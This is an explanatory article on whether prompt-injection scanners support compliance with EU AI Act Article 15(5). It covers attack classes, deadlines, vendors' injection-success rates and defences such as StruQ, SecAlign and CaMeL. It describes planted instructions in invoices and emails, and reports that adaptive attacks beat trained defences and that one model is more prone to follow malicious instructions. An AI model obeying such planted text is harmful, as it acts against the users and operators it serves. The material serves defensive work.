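### What Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires

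A company may also want to use its scanner as evidence that it complies with the law. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to withstand outsiders who use a system's weaknesses to change how it works or what it produces. The official text, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, also lists kinds of attack and weakness that technical solutions must address "where appropriate".

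| Class in Article 15(5) | What it concerns | What an injection scanner is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data | Nothing |
| Model poisoning | Manipulated pre-trained components | Nothing |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs meant to cause a mistake | Planted instructions in the text it inspects |
| Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to obtain protected information | At most, instructions to reveal such information |
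| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | Nothing, because the scanner leaves the model unchanged |

The list does not name prompt injection. The Act describes evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is broad enough to include a planted instruction if an unauthorised action counts as a mistake. This broad reading seems more natural because the assistant has done something it should not have, although anyone who sees prompt injection as a failure of separation could object to calling it a mistake. The choice of reading matters less because the general duty to resist attacks on a system's use, outputs or performance would apply either way.

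Even if adversarial examples are defined broadly enough to include prompt injection, the insurer's scanner is evidence of protection against only some of them. It checks typed text for instructions aimed at one model. Assessing the damage model would require knowing how accurate it remains on altered photographs and whether its developer used adversarial training.

Both classes of poisoning happen before the scanner has anything to inspect. If the fraud model learned from falsely labelled claims, every message in the chat could pass the scan and the scores would still be wrong. People sometimes use "poisoning" for text planted in documents that a chatbot retrieves. A scanner might catch that text, but the Act defines its two classes by training data and pre-trained components, so catching it would not show that the scanner covers either class.

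The paragraph also requires more than detection, since it refers to measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A scanner that only writes to a log detects some of them, but the owner also needs a procedure for handling the attacks it detects and people to carry it out.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of changes in a model's output from non-adversarial ones, such as a shift in the kind of data the model receives. For example, the damage model might make errors on photographs taken in heavy rain without anyone having attacked it. Another part of Article 15 deals with errors and faults, and evidence about attackers doesn't help there.

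#### What "where appropriate" allows

The words "where appropriate" mean that a provider does not need a measure against every listed class in every system. For example, a system without a language model does not need an injection scanner. But the provider cannot choose measures arbitrarily, because the same paragraph requires solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page similarly calls for solutions tailored to a system's risks and context.

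So a provider that leaves a class out should be able to explain why. That would be easy for some systems but hard for a damage model that accepts photographs from people who stand to gain from a high estimate. The explanation depends on the customer's system, so a scanner vendor cannot supply it. For the same reason, no scanner can by itself make a system "compliant with Article 15(5)".

Article 15 may not apply to the car insurer. For insurance, the Act's Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover, so Article 15 would apply to a health insurer that used a model to set people's premiums.

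#### The dates and the draft standard

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that there are now two deadlines. Stand-alone systems under Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. AI systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028. The annotated *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for this article. A vendor who advertises compliance in December 2026 is therefore claiming to be ready for a duty that does not yet apply.

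If the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, is still a draft and does not yet provide that presumption. It was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. The remaining steps are closing the enquiry and holding a formal vote.

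CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of Europe's standards bodies, adopted an exceptional measure to speed up their AI standards, which lets them skip the vote after a positive enquiry. If they do, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The draft's scope repeats the Act's list, including "where appropriate". According to DIN, the German standards institute, it also offers objective criteria for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". If the final version keeps that approach, an assessor would judge the insurer's scanner against a particular goal, such as stopping typed instructions, rather than against all of Article 15(5).

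The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to publish something close to a coverage claim with its conditions. Under Article 13, a system's instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that its provider tested, along with known circumstances that could affect them.

### How vendors describe their coverage

Some vendors already publish most of the five parts. OpenRouter states which channels its scanner reads and which it may miss. It leaves customers to measure false alarms on their own traffic, which is reasonable because the rate depends on it. PromptShield's developer states which attacks the rules do not cover. Both deserve credit for publishing these limits where customers will find them.

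Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes the attacker in more detail. It specifies the models, the channel, the class of attack and an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. These models are no longer the latest, but the comparison is unusually informative.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
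|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The claim "Claude in the browser has safeguards against prompt injection" would have been true of both the earlier and the improved safeguards. The earlier ones stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five.

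The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the chance that a determined attacker succeeds, since the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%, of the environments. Successes probably cluster in the weaker environments, so the real share of environments should be lower, but the 1.4% alone isn't enough to work out how much lower.

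The comparison also has no false-positive rate, so it shows that the improved safeguards stop many more attacks but not whether they interrupt more harmless browsing. In the same article, Anthropic calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

News coverage tends to omit the conditions under which a result was measured. The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, and described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, no successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is excellent, but calling the model "immune" would be too strong even for scenarios of the same kind, and would be a guess for other channels.

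Vendors differ a great deal in how much they publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four of them:

| Vendor and model | Channels with an injection test | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services | No, a single score on known attacks |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None published | No |
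| Meta, Llama and its safety tools | AgentDojo's simulated tasks | No |

An empty cell means that a buyer has nothing to compare, not that the model is weak. The table also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has since added the GPT-5.6 results that TechRepublic described, which separate direct injection from attacks through tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note on its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies equally to an injection scanner with a perfect score, and more vendors could include it in their own reports.

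### Controls for what the scanner misses

A better scanner or a different threshold would not close most of the insurer's gaps. The insurer needs controls elsewhere in the system, and each of those also leaves gaps.

#### Training the model to resist

If a planted instruction gets past the scanner, the next defence is a target model that ignores it. Two published methods train models to do this. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them. The application removes any such markers from the data so that an outsider can't imitate the boundary. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the right answer ignores it.

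In *SecAlign* (2024), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues train on pairs of answers. For a prompt x with a planted instruction, answer a does what the user asked and answer b does what the attacker asked. The training program reduces the penalty

−log σ( β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and σ is the formula that turns a detector's total into a score between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the penalty reacts to changes from the original model. The penalty falls as answer a becomes more likely and answer b less likely. The model therefore learns to avoid b as well as to give a, whereas StruQ trains it only on the right answer.

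SecAlign reduced the success rate of the attacks tested in its paper to below 10%. Nasr and colleagues later found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against StruQ and a successor to SecAlign.

Commercial models have improved quickly. The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The rates were 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. If that benchmark had not changed, the rate for Fable 5.1 must have been below 2.0%.

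Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every reported injection test, but cautioned that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Smaller models are improving too. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

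These are impressive figures, and for the insurer's assistant, changing the model might well do more than changing the scanner. But a 2% rate is less comforting when many applications use the same model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A message that works on one assistant will often work on the others, so the results would not be a thousand independent trials.

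Training also can't determine what a user has authorised. A model that ignores every instruction in the data it reads would be unable to help Ines when she asks it to do whatever the choir secretary's email requests. And training the assistant has no effect on the insurer's other two models.

#### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does not depend on the model recognising a planted instruction. Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant to read a repair invoice and send the total to the claims team. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

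1. One language model receives only the customer's request and writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the total, send it to the claims team.
2. A separate program runs these steps in order and keeps a record of where each value came from.
3. When a step requires reading the invoice, a second language model does it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
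4. Before each tool call, the separate program checks the values against a policy, for example that details from an invoice may go only to the claims team.

An instruction in the invoice to book a new bumper reaches only the model without tools. The instruction cannot add a booking to the program, because the program was written before any model read the invoice. This protection holds whether the injected text is a polite request or a meaningless string, in any channel that the design treats as untrusted.

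CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seems a modest loss for the protection, although the insurer would also have to rebuild its assistant and write the security policies.

The guarantee covers which actions the assistant takes, but not whether the values it uses are correct. Text in the invoice could still make the second model return €4,000 instead of €400, and the assistant would then send the wrong total to the right people. Similarly, an altered photograph can still make the damage model return a wrong estimate. The design is also awkward for tasks where the user wants the data to determine the plan, such as "do what the garage's letter asks".

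#### Limiting permissions and asking a person

The insurer can also limit what a successful attack achieves. The assistant might have read-only access to one customer's claim at a time, and it could prepare repair bookings for staff to confirm. If the surrounding program enforces these limits, they hold even when both the scanner and the model fail.

Limiting the assistant's permissions does not prevent harm that needs no special permission. The assistant could still give a customer false information about a policy, or include a planted falsehood in a summary that staff rely on. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed that people asked to approve many harmless requests start to approve dangerous ones too. Human approval is more useful for a few bookings a day, with the invoice and the policy on the same screen, than for every step the assistant takes.

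The insurer can defend the damage model with adversarial training and by inspecting the car when the estimate is high. Many altered images would still succeed after adversarial training, and small claims would not trigger an inspection, so an attacker might settle for many modest overpayments. Staff can investigate a random sample of claims with low fraud scores, which would catch some claimants who have learned to keep their scores low. To guard against poisoning, the insurer needs to control who can add or relabel training records and to compare a sample of them with the original files. Neither measure would reveal a fault in a pre-trained component that the insurer bought.

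### A scope statement for a scanner

With these controls, the insurer could replace the sentence on its website with one that an auditor can check. The figures in this example are invented.

> The scanner checks messages that customers type into version 4 of the chat assistant for instructions to do something the insurer has not authorised. It does not inspect uploaded documents, pictures, voice messages or the results of the assistant's searches. In October 2026, at the current threshold, it flagged 410 of 500 typed injections (82%) and 60 of 30,000 harmless customer messages (0.2%). The injections were fixed texts in English and German. The insurer has not tested the scanner against attackers who change their wording after a failed attempt, and expects it to catch fewer of their attacks. The scanner does not protect the damage model or the fraud score, and it is not a control against altered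 photographs, claim details chosen to lower the fraud score, or tampering with training data. When the scanner flags a message, the assistant pauses and a member of staff reads it. The assistant cannot confirm a repair booking or change a claim, whether or not the scanner flags anything. The insurer repeats the test after any change to the assistant, the scanner or the threshold.
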